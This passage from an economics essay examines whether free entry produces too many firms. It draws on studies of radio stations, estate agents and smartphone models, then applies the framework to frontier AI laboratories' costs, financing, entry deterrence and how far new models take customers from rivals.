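They used advertising prices, station numbers and listening figures, which covered 135 American metropolitan areas in the 1996 working paper, to estimate how total listening and revenue change as stations enter. They then inferred each market's fixed costs from free entry, which implies that existing stations cover their costs but one more would not. The estimated loss from free entry to stations and advertisers was 45% of the industry's revenue in the published article and 40% in the working paper.

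That figure excludes listeners' gains because nobody observes what they would pay. Berry and Waldfogel calculated that free entry would be optimal if programming were worth about three times as much to marginal listeners as those listeners are worth to advertisers. At the working paper's advertising price of 4.5 cents per listener-hour, the threshold is about 14 cents per listener-hour.

Their model treated all local stations in a market as equally close substitutes. This could exaggerate business stealing, because a jazz station takes fewer listeners from a news station than another news station would. *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2015) dropped this assumption and studied 163 American markets in 2001. In this paper's model, listeners regard stations of the same format as closer substitutes than stations of different formats, and advertisers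 pay less per listener as total listening grows.

They also needed less guesswork about fixed costs. If a city has three rock stations, running one can cost no more than the revenue it earns. It must also cost more than a fourth station would earn, or a fourth would have opened. The cost lies between these two figures, and the range was narrow for formats that already had stations. The researchers then searched for the set of stations that would maximise the combined gains of stations and advertisers. The table shows results from a version of the model in which stations differ in format but not in quality.

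| Format | Average number of stations | Best number for stations and advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 3.35 | 1.38 |
| News and talk | 3.08 | 1.35 |
| Rock | 2.33 | 1.09 |
| Country | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| Religious | 1.66 | 0.81 |
| Urban | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Spanish | 1.34 | 0.60 |
| Current hits | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Oldies | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Other | 2.12 | 1.07 |
| All formats | 19.58 | 9.79 |

Half the stations were surplus by this measure. In most formats the share was between 50% and 60%, and allowing for differences in quality hardly changed it. The version published in 2016 gives the same range. The current hits and oldies formats had less excess because most markets had at most one such station.

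Berry and colleagues applied the older approach to the 2001 data and found that 74% of stations were surplus, almost the same share as in the 1993 data. Accounting for formats therefore reduced the estimate from about four times the efficient number of stations to about twice. They could not attribute the whole change to variety, because the two models also estimate fixed costs differently. Even so, treating different products as alike could roughly double the measured excess.

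The study also found too much spending on quality. In 72 of 90 markets with a high-quality mainstream station, and 74 of 78 with a high-quality news or talk station, converting one such station to low quality would have raised the combined gains of stations and advertisers. Upgrading a low-quality station would not have clearly helped in any market. A station that improves its programmes attracts listeners from its rivals, so business stealing can lead firms to spend too much as well as lead too many firms to enter.

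Berry and colleagues tried two ways of valuing listeners' losses in money. Closing the surplus stations would benefit stations and advertisers by $1.8 billion a year, but about 6 million people would stop listening. Those people would have to value a year of radio at $299 each to cancel the gain. A basic satellite-radio subscription cost $173.80 a year in 2013, and the researchers took this as an upper limit on what ordinary radio is worth. That limit is doubtful, because people who decline to buy satellite radio already have free radio, so their refusal is weak evidence of what they would pay if the free stations disappeared. The calculation also leaves out the losses of people who keep listening but lose a favourite station.

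The other method used the listening model to measure listeners' lost satisfaction. For those losses to exactly cancel the $1.8 billion, each New Yorker aged 12 or over would have to value access to all the city's stations at about $44 a year. Berry and colleagues considered this high because less than 15% of the population listens to radio. But that is the share listening in an average quarter-hour between 6 a.m. and midnight. A 15% share would mean each person listens for about 2.7 hours a day on average, so $44 a year comes to about 4.5 cents an hour, which does not seem implausible.

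A narrower test is more persuasive. Even if free listening is valued highly enough to cancel the whole $1.8 billion, closing one rock station in New York would lose listeners $5.3 million and gain stations and advertisers $6.4 million. The radio evidence therefore supports closing some stations, but the case for closing half depends on the value of free listening, which nobody has measured.

In radio, Berry and Waldfogel (1999) found that greater concentration of ownership reduced the number of stations and increased the variety of programming. *Mergers, Station Entry, and Programming Variety in Radio Broadcasting* compares 243 American markets in 1993 and 1997. Mergers between those years raised a standard index of concentration in major markets by almost 65%. But jointly owned stations in the same market were more likely than unrelated ones to broadcast in similar formats. Berry and Waldfogel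 consider their results consistent with preemption, in which an owner fills the gaps around its existing stations to leave no room for a rival.

### Estate agents

Entry has a different effect when it does not lower the price. American estate agents typically charged about 6% of a home's sale price, so an agent would earn $12,000 from selling a $200,000 house and $24,000 from selling a $400,000 one, although the second sale may take no more work. If anyone can become an agent, a city where homes cost twice as much attracts agents until they earn no more than agents elsewhere. That city ends up with about twice as many agents per house sold, and each sells half as many houses. Sellers there pay twice as much commission, while the additional agents' time produces little.

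Hsieh and Moretti (2003), in *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?*, looked for this pattern in American census data from 1980 and 1990. In cities where land prices rose, estate agents became a larger share of workers and sold fewer houses per hour, while their real wages did not change. Because it was easy to become an agent, higher commissions attracted more agents instead of raising pay.

Hsieh and Moretti could not completely rule out that agents in expensive cities gave better service. But they found that buyers there spent only slightly longer searching and that houses sold sooner, which makes it less likely that each sale needed much more work. Their evidence compares cities over time, so it shows how the waste grows with house prices more clearly than it shows how many agents would be best.

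The fixed commission makes this market resemble the cartel in the previous section, where sixteen firms sold no more than one would have. An additional real estate agent neither lowers the fee nor leads many more people to move, so nearly all of his sales come from other agents. By the break-even rule, better service or some other unpriced benefit would have to be worth almost the whole cost of his time to justify his entry.

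### Smartphones

By contrast, Fan and Yang (2020) concluded in *Competition, Product Proliferation, and Welfare* that the United States had too few smartphone models. They analyzed products rather than firms, so their conclusion does not mean that too few companies made phones.

Fan and Yang used monthly prices and sales for 260 phone models from 18 manufacturers, sold through the four national carriers between January 2009 and March 2013. They estimated how buyers weigh battery life, camera resolution, screen size and other features, and what each phone cost to make. They inferred the fixed cost of offering a phone from the manufacturers' choices. Dropping a model that a company sells must not raise its profit, which gives an upper limit on the fixed cost, and adding a model it left out must not raise its profit either, which gives a lower limit.

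Fan and Yang then changed the selection of phones on sale in March 2013 and recalculated prices. Removing any one or two models lowered total welfare, even after they credited the largest possible saving in fixed costs. Adding a phone that filled a gap in the range of quality produced a net gain for buyers, carriers and manufacturers combined, unless its fixed cost was more than about 2.3 times the lower limit on that cost. The removal test is the stronger evidence because its result holds under the least favourable assumption about fixed costs, whereas the new phone's fixed cost could in principle be higher than they assumed.

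A company with several products has a reason not to launch another, because the new product would take sales from its existing ones. Samsung, which sold 11 smartphones at a time on average, counts those losses when it considers a new phone but ignores the sales it would take from Apple or LG. A market is therefore more likely to have too few products when companies own several than when every product has a different owner. AI laboratories also sell several models at once, so their product ranges could be too narrow even if there were too many laboratories.

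Fan and Yang also simulated a merger of Samsung and LG. The merged company would drop three phones on average, and its competitors would together add one. Prices would rise, and buyers' gains and total welfare would fall. Mergers of Samsung with Motorola and of LG with Motorola gave similar results. The merged Samsung and LG could choose among 36 phones, which allows about 69 billion combinations, so Fan and Yang used a search method that is not guaranteed to find the best one. In small trials where they could check every combination, the method missed the best one less than 1.1% of the time.

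By contrast, mergers widened variety in radio, so the effect of a merger depends on the market. Fan and Yang compare their result with Thomas Wollmann's study of commercial trucks, in which changes in the range of products reduced the harm from a merger. Legal weight limits divide trucks into separate segments, and a merger would leave one company with high profits in some segments unless rivals entered. Smartphones have no such sharp divisions, so rivals had less reason to fill the gaps that the merged company left.

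### What to measure before calling entry excessive

An analyst needs the following information about the latest firm to enter an industry, or the next one that might:

- **Where its sales come from.** Count the sales that rivals would have made without it, and check whether any rival sold more because of it. Treating different products as alike will overstate the number of stolen sales, as it did in radio.
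- **The margin on those stolen sales.** Subtract marginal cost from the price, not average cost, which includes fixed costs that the rivals still have to pay.
- **How prices respond to entry.** If they stay put, as estate agents' commissions did, newcomers bring few additional sales. If they fall sharply, total sales may grow enough to justify another firm.
- **The fixed cost in real resources.** Subtract anything the firm could resell, and any pay that exceeds what people or equipment would earn elsewhere. Add whatever competition leads each firm to overspend on quality.
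- **What buyers gain beyond the price.** This requires estimates of how buyers would choose if the new product disappeared. Users who pay nothing need a separate valuation.
- **Suppliers' profits.** An entrant that increases total sales also raises the profits of any supplier that charges more than its own marginal cost. The size of that gain depends on who sets the input price and how.
- **Who owns the firms.** Shared investors may keep rivals out or soften competition enough to attract them. One firm's ownership of several products affects the range on offer.
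- **Effects on outsiders.** These include knowledge that rivals can use for free and any danger to people who are not customers.

The newcomer's entry is excessive if the margin its rivals lose exceeds the sum of its own profit, the gains buyers keep from added variety, suppliers' additional profits and the net benefit to outsiders.

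## What a frontier laboratory must spend, and who has entered

The number of firms a market can support depends on each firm's fixed cost relative to the size of the market. Outsiders had to guess at AI laboratories' fixed costs until 2026, when OpenAI's audited accounts leaked and Anthropic published its own accounts so that it could sell shares.

### Two sets of accounts

In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron (2026) published figures from OpenAI's accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified.

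| $ billions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Serving customers ("cost of revenue") | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| Administration | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Research and development made up 56% of OpenAI's costs in 2025 and exceeded its revenue by about $6 billion. Of that spending, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks this was most likely for training models. The other $8.59 billion must have covered researchers' pay, data and any computing bought elsewhere.

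Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool and does not disclose how that pool is divided, but it does report the cost of serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses that figure to estimate the rest. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on paying customers and at most $0.64 billion on free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier.

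Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, it took $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, three times the 2024 amount. In the first nine months of 2026 it took $18.8 billion out of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The remaining $15.7 billion includes sales costs and charges for a donation programme, so it is only an upper limit on staff pay. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives a headcount of about 5,300, up about 170% in a year when revenue rose about 1,200%.

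Some of the computing bill is a transfer rather than a cost to society. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that in the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long contracts. The premium goes to the owners of scarce chips, just as the extra pay described in the previous section goes to specialist teams.

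### Costs that return with every model

Each new model needs its own final training run, and the cost varies widely. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, and outside guesses for GPT-5 go as high as about $1 billion. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI increased its training computation about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expects the growth to resume, though perhaps not for long. OpenAI's research budget still grew two and a half times in 2025, so the size of the final run is a poor guide to the fixed cost of staying in the market.

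Experiments cost more than final training runs. If final runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2024, they would have cost roughly $1 billion of the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research. Each new model starts another round of experiments, so they have no natural end.

Data used to mean human writing, which a laboratory could collect once and reuse. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that progress now depends more on virtual environments in which a model attempts hard problems and learns from checked answers. Engineers have to build these environments, and the training itself uses more computing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists data separately in its published figures, and much of the cost of data is probably counted under pay and computing.

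Serving customers is the main marginal cost, but long contracts make some of it fixed. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 whether or not it uses the chips, and can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. By contrast, either party can end Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. That deal is worth up to $120.5 billion.

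Sales and marketing was OpenAI's fastest-growing expense, rising fivefold in a year. Part of such spending rises with sales, as when a cloud company takes a cut for reselling the model. After serving costs, Anthropic has 85 cents left of each dollar of revenue. Partner fees and marketing reduce that to 66 cents.

Goldstein and Salib cite estimates from Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training the largest models doubles about every eight months, while the cost of training a model of a given ability halves in about the same time. If both trends last for two years, the largest training run will cost eight times as much as it does today, and a company will be able to match today's best model for an eighth of what that costs now.

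### Why a larger market may not bring more laboratories

In the seven-firm example, each newcomer paid the same $1 million however large the market was, so a larger market would have attracted more firms. John Sutton studied industries where the cost of entry instead grows with the market, most fully in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In these industries, firms can attract buyers by spending more on research or advertising, and that spending is more profitable in a larger market. Firms raise these fixed costs to compete, and newcomers have to match them. Sutton called the costs "endogenous" because they result from competition and not from technology alone.

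In his model, buyers spend a fixed total of S dollars and choose whichever product offers the most quality for the price. Firms first decide how much to spend on quality and then choose quantities. A firm's earnings before fixed costs equal S multiplied by the square of its market share, so each of four equal firms earns S/16. If one of them makes its product 1% better than the others', its share rises from 25% to about 25.56%, and its earnings rise by about 4.5%. If 1% more quality also costs 4.5% more, a firm that spends everything it earns on quality gains nothing by spending more or less, and a fifth firm could not cover its costs. In that case the market has four firms, whatever the value of S.

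In general, if 1% more quality costs γ% more, the number of firms under free entry satisfies

N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2

Market size does not appear in this equation. The table compares the result for γ = 4.5 with a market in which every firm pays exactly $1 billion.

| Buyers' total spending | Firms when each pays a set $1 billion | Firms when they compete on quality | Spending on quality by each |
|---|---|---|---|
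| $16 billion | 4 | 4 | $1 billion |
| $160 billion | 12 | 4 | $10 billion |
| $1,600 billion | 40 | 4 | $100 billion |

Four firms are still too many. If the government limited the $160 billion market to three, each would spend slightly more on quality, about $10.5 billion, because a lead would bring in more customers. Prices would be 12.5% higher, but buyers and firms together would be about $4.7 billion better off, because three research programmes would cost less than four and the products would be slightly better. So an industry can have excess entry even when it has only a few firms, each spending heavily.

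The two companies' accounts partly fit Sutton's model, in which research spending rises in proportion to the market. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5 times and its research spending 2.5 times. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14 times and its computing for research and training about five times. Research spending clearly rises with the market, but at both companies it rose more slowly than revenue. One or two years of figures cannot show which pattern will last, especially when the companies' revenue was still catching up with earlier spending.

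The number of firms in the model depends on γ, which measures how steeply cost rises with quality. Goldstein and Salib say that doubling an AI model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. If that means a thousandfold increase, γ is about 10 and the market has room for six firms. But if a small gain in reliability lets an AI model take over a whole job, buyers may value the better model at far more than its benchmark score suggests. γ would then be lower, and fewer laboratories would survive.

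Sutton's argument also requires each firm to pay for its own quality. If followers can copy most of what the leaders discover, the leaders' spending does not keep followers out, and the number of firms can grow with the market.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Railways are the usual example, because a second track between the same towns adds cost but few passengers. The law professor Tejas Narechania has argued that AI may be a natural monopoly, since a model is expensive to train and cheap to run. He adds that the first successful company would collect data from its users, improve its model and attract still more users.

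Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe large economies of scale and scope that may concentrate the market. Economies of scope arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could, as when one model writes both essays and computer code. They worry that the market could tip towards one leader, and that companies that own both models and the chips or software around them could shut out rivals. In September 2024 they did not think this had happened, and they described competition as fierce.

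Goldstein and Salib reject the natural-monopoly view. They argue that fixed costs are small relative to demand, since GPT-5's training run cost perhaps $1 billion and OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue was more than $13 billion. They also argue that followers can soon match a leader at a fraction of the price, and that users' data matters less now that models learn in purpose-built environments. They add that if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, the waste from a second railway would soon have become insignificant.

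Goldstein and Salib's comparison of fixed cost with revenue uses the wrong figure for a frontier laboratory. OpenAI's research budget in 2025 was $19.18 billion, so its fixed costs were about one and a half times its revenue, not a thirteenth of it. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that laboratories were losing money and attribute the losses to investment in research and growth, but a company that stopped that investment would not stay at the frontier for long.

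The figure better fits a lab that follows the frontier. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this excludes the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published training costs also exclude research, and that anyone can now build a similar model for about the same sum. Their reply supports cheap entry behind the frontier but not at it.

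A large market doesn't stop an industry from being a natural monopoly in the strict sense either. If firms have equal fixed costs and constant marginal cost, one firm can always serve everyone at the lowest total cost, as in the seven-firm market. Goldstein and Salib respond with the example of a ping-pong ball factory, which may reach capacity, and then a second firm can build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. Chips have a capacity in this sense, but a trained model does not, because a laboratory can copy it onto as many chips as it can obtain. A large market does spread the cost of duplication over more customers.

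The disagreement therefore matters more for how many laboratories can survive, and how much the surplus ones waste, than for whether one would be cheapest. If the set-up cost in that market were $10 million instead of $1 million, closer to the natural-monopoly view, one firm would enter and one would be best, though the monopolist would overcharge. If the set-up cost were only $100,000, closer to Goldstein and Salib's view, 24 firms would enter and eight would be best, but the loss would be 3.9% of what the market could yield, compared with 7.8% at $1 million. Excess entry is most worrying between these extremes, where several firms can survive and each costs a lot to set up.

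Goldstein and Salib also defend some market power, because the prospect of profit encourages innovation. That argument supports having fewer laboratories than free entry would produce only if the smaller group would still explore as many ideas.

### Entry and exit since 2022

Korinek and Vipra observed in September 2023 that GPT-4 had a large technological lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. The table lists some of the main entries and exits, including those of companies that never reached the frontier.

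| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta (US) | Released its first Llama model, which was below the frontier |
| 2023 | xAI (US) | Elon Musk founded it; its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three 17 months later |
| 2023 | Google (US and UK) | Merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind |
| 2023 | Mistral (France) | Founded in Paris; Microsoft later invested |
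| 2024 | Inflection (US) | Microsoft hired its co-founders and most of its staff and paid $650 million for a licence |
| 2024 | Adept and Character.ai (US) | Made similar deals with Amazon and Google respectively |
| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence (US and Israel) | OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded it |
| 2024 | DeepSeek (China) | Released V3, which users can download and run themselves |
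| 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | OpenAI's former chief technology officer founded it |
| By mid-2026 | xAI (US) | Had become part of SpaceX, which now rents chips to rival laboratories |

Companies entered easily behind the frontier, but far fewer entered at it. In 2026 Goldstein and Salib counted three companies at the leading edge, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with xAI as a possible fourth. They placed open developers such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen below these companies, with models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. Korinek and Vipra took xAI's rapid rise as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete at the top. The spending required has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI's research budget alone was $7.81 billion in 2024.

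None of the departures in the table was a bankruptcy. Larger companies hired the staff and licensed the technology, in deals that Korinek and Vipra call "acquisitions-by-proxy". Competition authorities took an interest in whether the Inflection deal was in effect a takeover. Such deals let investors in a failed laboratory recover some of their money, which makes entry more attractive. They also reduce the waste when a laboratory proves surplus, because its researchers go on working elsewhere.

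### Rivals who are also suppliers and shareholders

Cloud and chip companies finance most of the independent laboratories. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell it computing, resell Claude and compete with it. The table combines these links with investments recorded by Korinek and Vipra and by Goldstein and Salib.

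| Company | Has invested in | Other dealings with laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Mistral, Inflection | Charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025; will sell Anthropic at least $44.9 billion of computing by 2033 |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Will sell Anthropic at least $110 billion of computing by 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | Owns Google DeepMind; Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to its cloud |
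| Nvidia | OpenAI, Inflection, Cohere | Its chips train and run most laboratories' models |
| SpaceX | Owns xAI | Rents Anthropic chips under a contract worth up to $120.5 billion |

Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such overlapping ownership can reduce or increase entry, as Vives and Vravosinos found, but only if the investors have some influence over the laboratories. Goldstein and Salib point out that neither Microsoft nor Amazon owns or controls its laboratory outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI clash as often as they cooperate. Shared ownership may therefore have had less effect on the laboratories' decisions than on who could raise money.

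The investors' role as suppliers probably matters more. Microsoft had put about $11 billion into OpenAI by 2024, and in 2025 alone OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, half of all its costs and more than its revenue. Microsoft had to spend some of that on running data centres, but a cloud company that earns a margin on computing may profit from a laboratory that never breaks even. It also profits when its laboratory's rivals rent from it. Such an investor has a reason to finance more laboratories than their profits alone would justify.

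The additional laboratories may still be worthwhile, because suppliers gain when total use of AI grows. If a newcomer only takes customers from another laboratory, the cloud company still earns money from the newcomer's research computing, but that money pays for duplicate work.

### How incumbents can keep newcomers out

Low prices are the traditional way to discourage entry. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text with its GPT-4 models by 92% in under 18 months, and that many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their variable costs. This resembled the price war that kept a second firm out in the earlier example. There were signs that some prices were below cost, though Korinek and Vipra warn that this is hard to judge in a young industry with high fixed costs.

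A low price today keeps out a newcomer only if the newcomer expects the price to stay low after it enters. Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit studied how a firm can make the threat of low prices believable by paying for capacity in advance. Anthropic's contracts could have this effect. If the company must pay for chips whether or not it uses them, serving one more customer on an idle chip costs it almost nothing, while a newcomer would have to rent capacity first. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, and a company that cannot serve more customers has no reason to cut its price, so the threat is weak for now. It would become credible if demand grew more slowly than expected and left chips idle.

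The evidence since 2024 suggests there is no price war, at least for Anthropic. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was minus 94% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. In the first half of 2026 it was about 85%. A margin that wide helps several laboratories recover their fixed costs. It is also hard to reconcile with a scenario Goldstein and Salib describe, in which competition leaves AI companies with huge revenues and very thin profit margins.

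Releasing a model for free can also discourage entry. Meta lets others download its Llama models, and Korinek and Vipra explain that this cost the company little because it earns its money from advertising. A newcomer whose model is no better than Llama cannot charge much for it. Meta was a latecomer that could not match the leaders, and it gave the model away to enter the market. Llama's licence excludes companies with at least 700 million monthly users, to keep rival social networks from benefiting.

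Openness also makes entry easier for companies that build specialised products, since they can adapt a free model such as Llama instead of training one from nothing. But it deters companies that hope to sell a general-purpose model slightly behind the frontier, because they would have to compete with a free one. Users gain in both cases, and economists regard zero as the efficient price for an existing model because one person's use of it leaves no less for others.

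Leading laboratories also shorten the time in which a newcomer can profit from a better model by quickly updating their own. After Google took first place in a popular ranking in August 2024, OpenAI updated its flagship model within a week. A newcomer must therefore expect to finance one model after another.

### Have too many laboratories already entered?

Free entry depends on the profit that a firm expects over its whole life, so the 2025 operating losses of OpenAI ($20.92 billion) and Anthropic (more than $8 billion) do not by themselves show that entry has gone past the break-even point. Firms record research as a cost immediately, although the models it produces earn money later.

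A rough correction is to compare each year's revenue with the previous year's research spending. In 2025 OpenAI had $5.57 billion left after the cost of serving customers. Even before paying for sales and administration, that was less than the $7.81 billion it spent on research in 2024. Anthropic did far better, with about $10.7 billion left in the first half of 2026 after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, which is most of the $12.65 billion it spent on everything in 2025. But the two companies' figures cover different years, and demand for AI grew quickly between them, so they don't show that Anthropic can support its costs and OpenAI cannot.

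Changes in the value of investors' claims inflated OpenAI's net loss, as they did Anthropic's. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI lost about $39 billion in 2025, but only $8 billion excluding restructuring charges and other non-cash items. Some non-cash items still reflect real costs, such as the researchers' time that a laboratory pays for in shares.

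Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but Rijo reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Its costs included the $5.0 billion of short-term computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also emphasises that growth had slowed.

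The laboratories' commitments make better sense as bets on later profit. Including those signed after the end of September, Anthropic's contracts total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a disappointing year or two but not a lasting shortfall of that size.

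OpenAI's plans were similar. In late 2025 it reportedly expected to lose $47 billion in 2028 and not to break even until 2030, when it expected revenue of $200 billion. Such plans quickly become outdated. Anthropic's ambitious forecast at the time was $15.2 billion of revenue for 2026, and it took in more than twice that in nine months.

Too many laboratories can enter even when each is making a sound bet. Suppose one laboratory will eventually earn profits worth $100 billion, each entrant is equally likely to be that one, and competing costs $10 billion. Ten laboratories will enter, each expecting to break even. Nine will lose everything they spent, and together the ten will spend as much as the prize is worth. Korinek and Vipra describe a milder version of this reasoning when they say that, if future rewards are enormous, it makes sense for companies to race to become the incumbent. Whether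 ten was too many depends on how much worse the result would have been with three, which can't be judged from the losses of the nine or the profits of the winner.

The laboratory that was least sure of entering provides better evidence about excess entry than the leaders do. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents chips to its rivals, and Anthropic's contract alone is worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. If SpaceX earns more by renting chips to a rival than by training another model on them, the market may have had one more developer than could cover its full costs, including the rent its chips could earn elsewhere. But SpaceX may also have had spare chips during a shortage that made them unusually valuable. It still develops its own models, and it can give notice on the Anthropic contract from early 2027.

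## How far the laboratories take customers from one another

Whether society would be better off without SpaceX's model business depends on its costs and on what share of its revenue would otherwise have gone to other laboratories. Economists call this share the diversion ratio.

If a new laboratory takes in $10 billion a year, and its customers would otherwise have spent $6 billion of that with its rivals, its diversion ratio is 60%. If the rivals keep 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, they lose $5.1 billion a year that could have paid for research. A new laboratory that only breaks even is then worth having if its customers, its suppliers and the public gain more than $5.1 billion a year beyond what it collects. With a diversion ratio of 20%, the required gain falls to $1.7 billion.

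The ratio of rivals' lost revenue to a newcomer's own revenue can exceed 100%. A newcomer that does the same work at half the price takes two dollars of revenue from its rivals for each dollar it earns, but its customers save the other dollar.

### What happens when a new model comes out

Nobody can observe what customers would have bought if a model had never appeared. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, therefore looked for indirect evidence in usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of competing models through one account. Some new models mostly attracted new users, while others mostly replaced existing models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) superseded this preliminary analysis with a larger one, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They measured use in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

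They write that the ideal experiment would give a random group of users access to a new model and withhold it from others. Without such an experiment, they tracked use of the five most popular existing models on OpenRouter for about 20 days before and after each of six successful releases. If a rival's use drops when the new model arrives, the new model probably took that use. If the rivals' use stays on its earlier path while total use rises, the new model probably found new demand. The comparison works only if nothing else disturbed the market at the time, such as a large developer joining OpenRouter, and if users did not switch simply because OpenRouter had withdrawn an old model.

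The last row of the table comes from Microsoft's records of which models each business customer of its Azure cloud service used between July 2023 and June 2025.

| New model | Where its use seems to have come from |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still kept many users |
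| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | New use; total demand grew along with it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Little or no visible loss for other popular models |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Unclear; DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing, but with no sudden break |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI) | New use; the other leading models continued on their earlier trends |
| GPT-4o, on Azure (OpenAI) | The two models that were most popular on Azure at the time |

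None of these releases clearly took its users from another laboratory. When Anthropic's new model replaces its old one, Anthropic bears the loss, so this is not business stealing between firms. The same probably applies to GPT-4o, because only OpenAI's models were widely used on Azure in those years. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented the results, concludes that demand for a new model rarely comes from other companies' users.

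Demirer and colleagues also report that Grok Code Fast 1 gained market share from Google and Anthropic. Both findings can be true, because a company's share can fall while its sales hold steady. If two laboratories sell 50 units each and a third enters with 25 units of new demand, the first two each fall from 50% of the market to 40% without losing any customers. Market shares alone therefore cannot measure business stealing.

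Grok's growth is also weak evidence of valuable new demand, because xAI subsidised the model and programmers could use it free in Roo Code, a popular coding app. Some of them may have used it for work worth less than the computing cost.

### Why a launch can hide the losses

A 20-day window can miss customers who leave slowly. MIT FutureTech was surprised that older models often keep their users after better ones appear, even on OpenRouter, where switching models is easy. It suggested that trying alternatives may be expensive, developers may have built their software around one model, or the models may differ in ways users care about. If either of the first two explanations is right, some customers may still leave months after a launch.

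OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. A programmer who cancels a subscription with Anthropic and starts using Grok through OpenRouter looks like new demand in its data. Most of OpenRouter's customers are app developers, many at young companies, and programming makes up nearly half of recent use. Other customers, such as banks and hospitals, may behave differently.

The larger problem is that a new model from an existing laboratory does not show how many customers the laboratory as a whole takes from its rivals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but if Anthropic had never existed, many of those programmers would have used another company's model. To find the diversion ratio for a whole laboratory, a researcher would need to see where its customers go when all its models disappear. A long outage would come closer to that experiment than a launch does, although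 some customers would wait for the service to return.

The products also differ, which affects both how many customers a newcomer takes and how much its own customers gain. On OpenRouter, Google's models led in just over half of the categories of use in late 2025, while Anthropic's led in programming until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, about the level of two or three equal firms. It was much lower for the marketplace as a whole. As with radio formats, treating all the laboratories as equally close rivals would therefore overstate how many customers some of them take from each other and understate it for others.

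*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, used votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' responses. It found that tastes varied significantly, mainly over style, such as tone, formatting and wordiness. Style alone is a weak reason for another research programme, because one laboratory could probably offer several styles at little extra cost.

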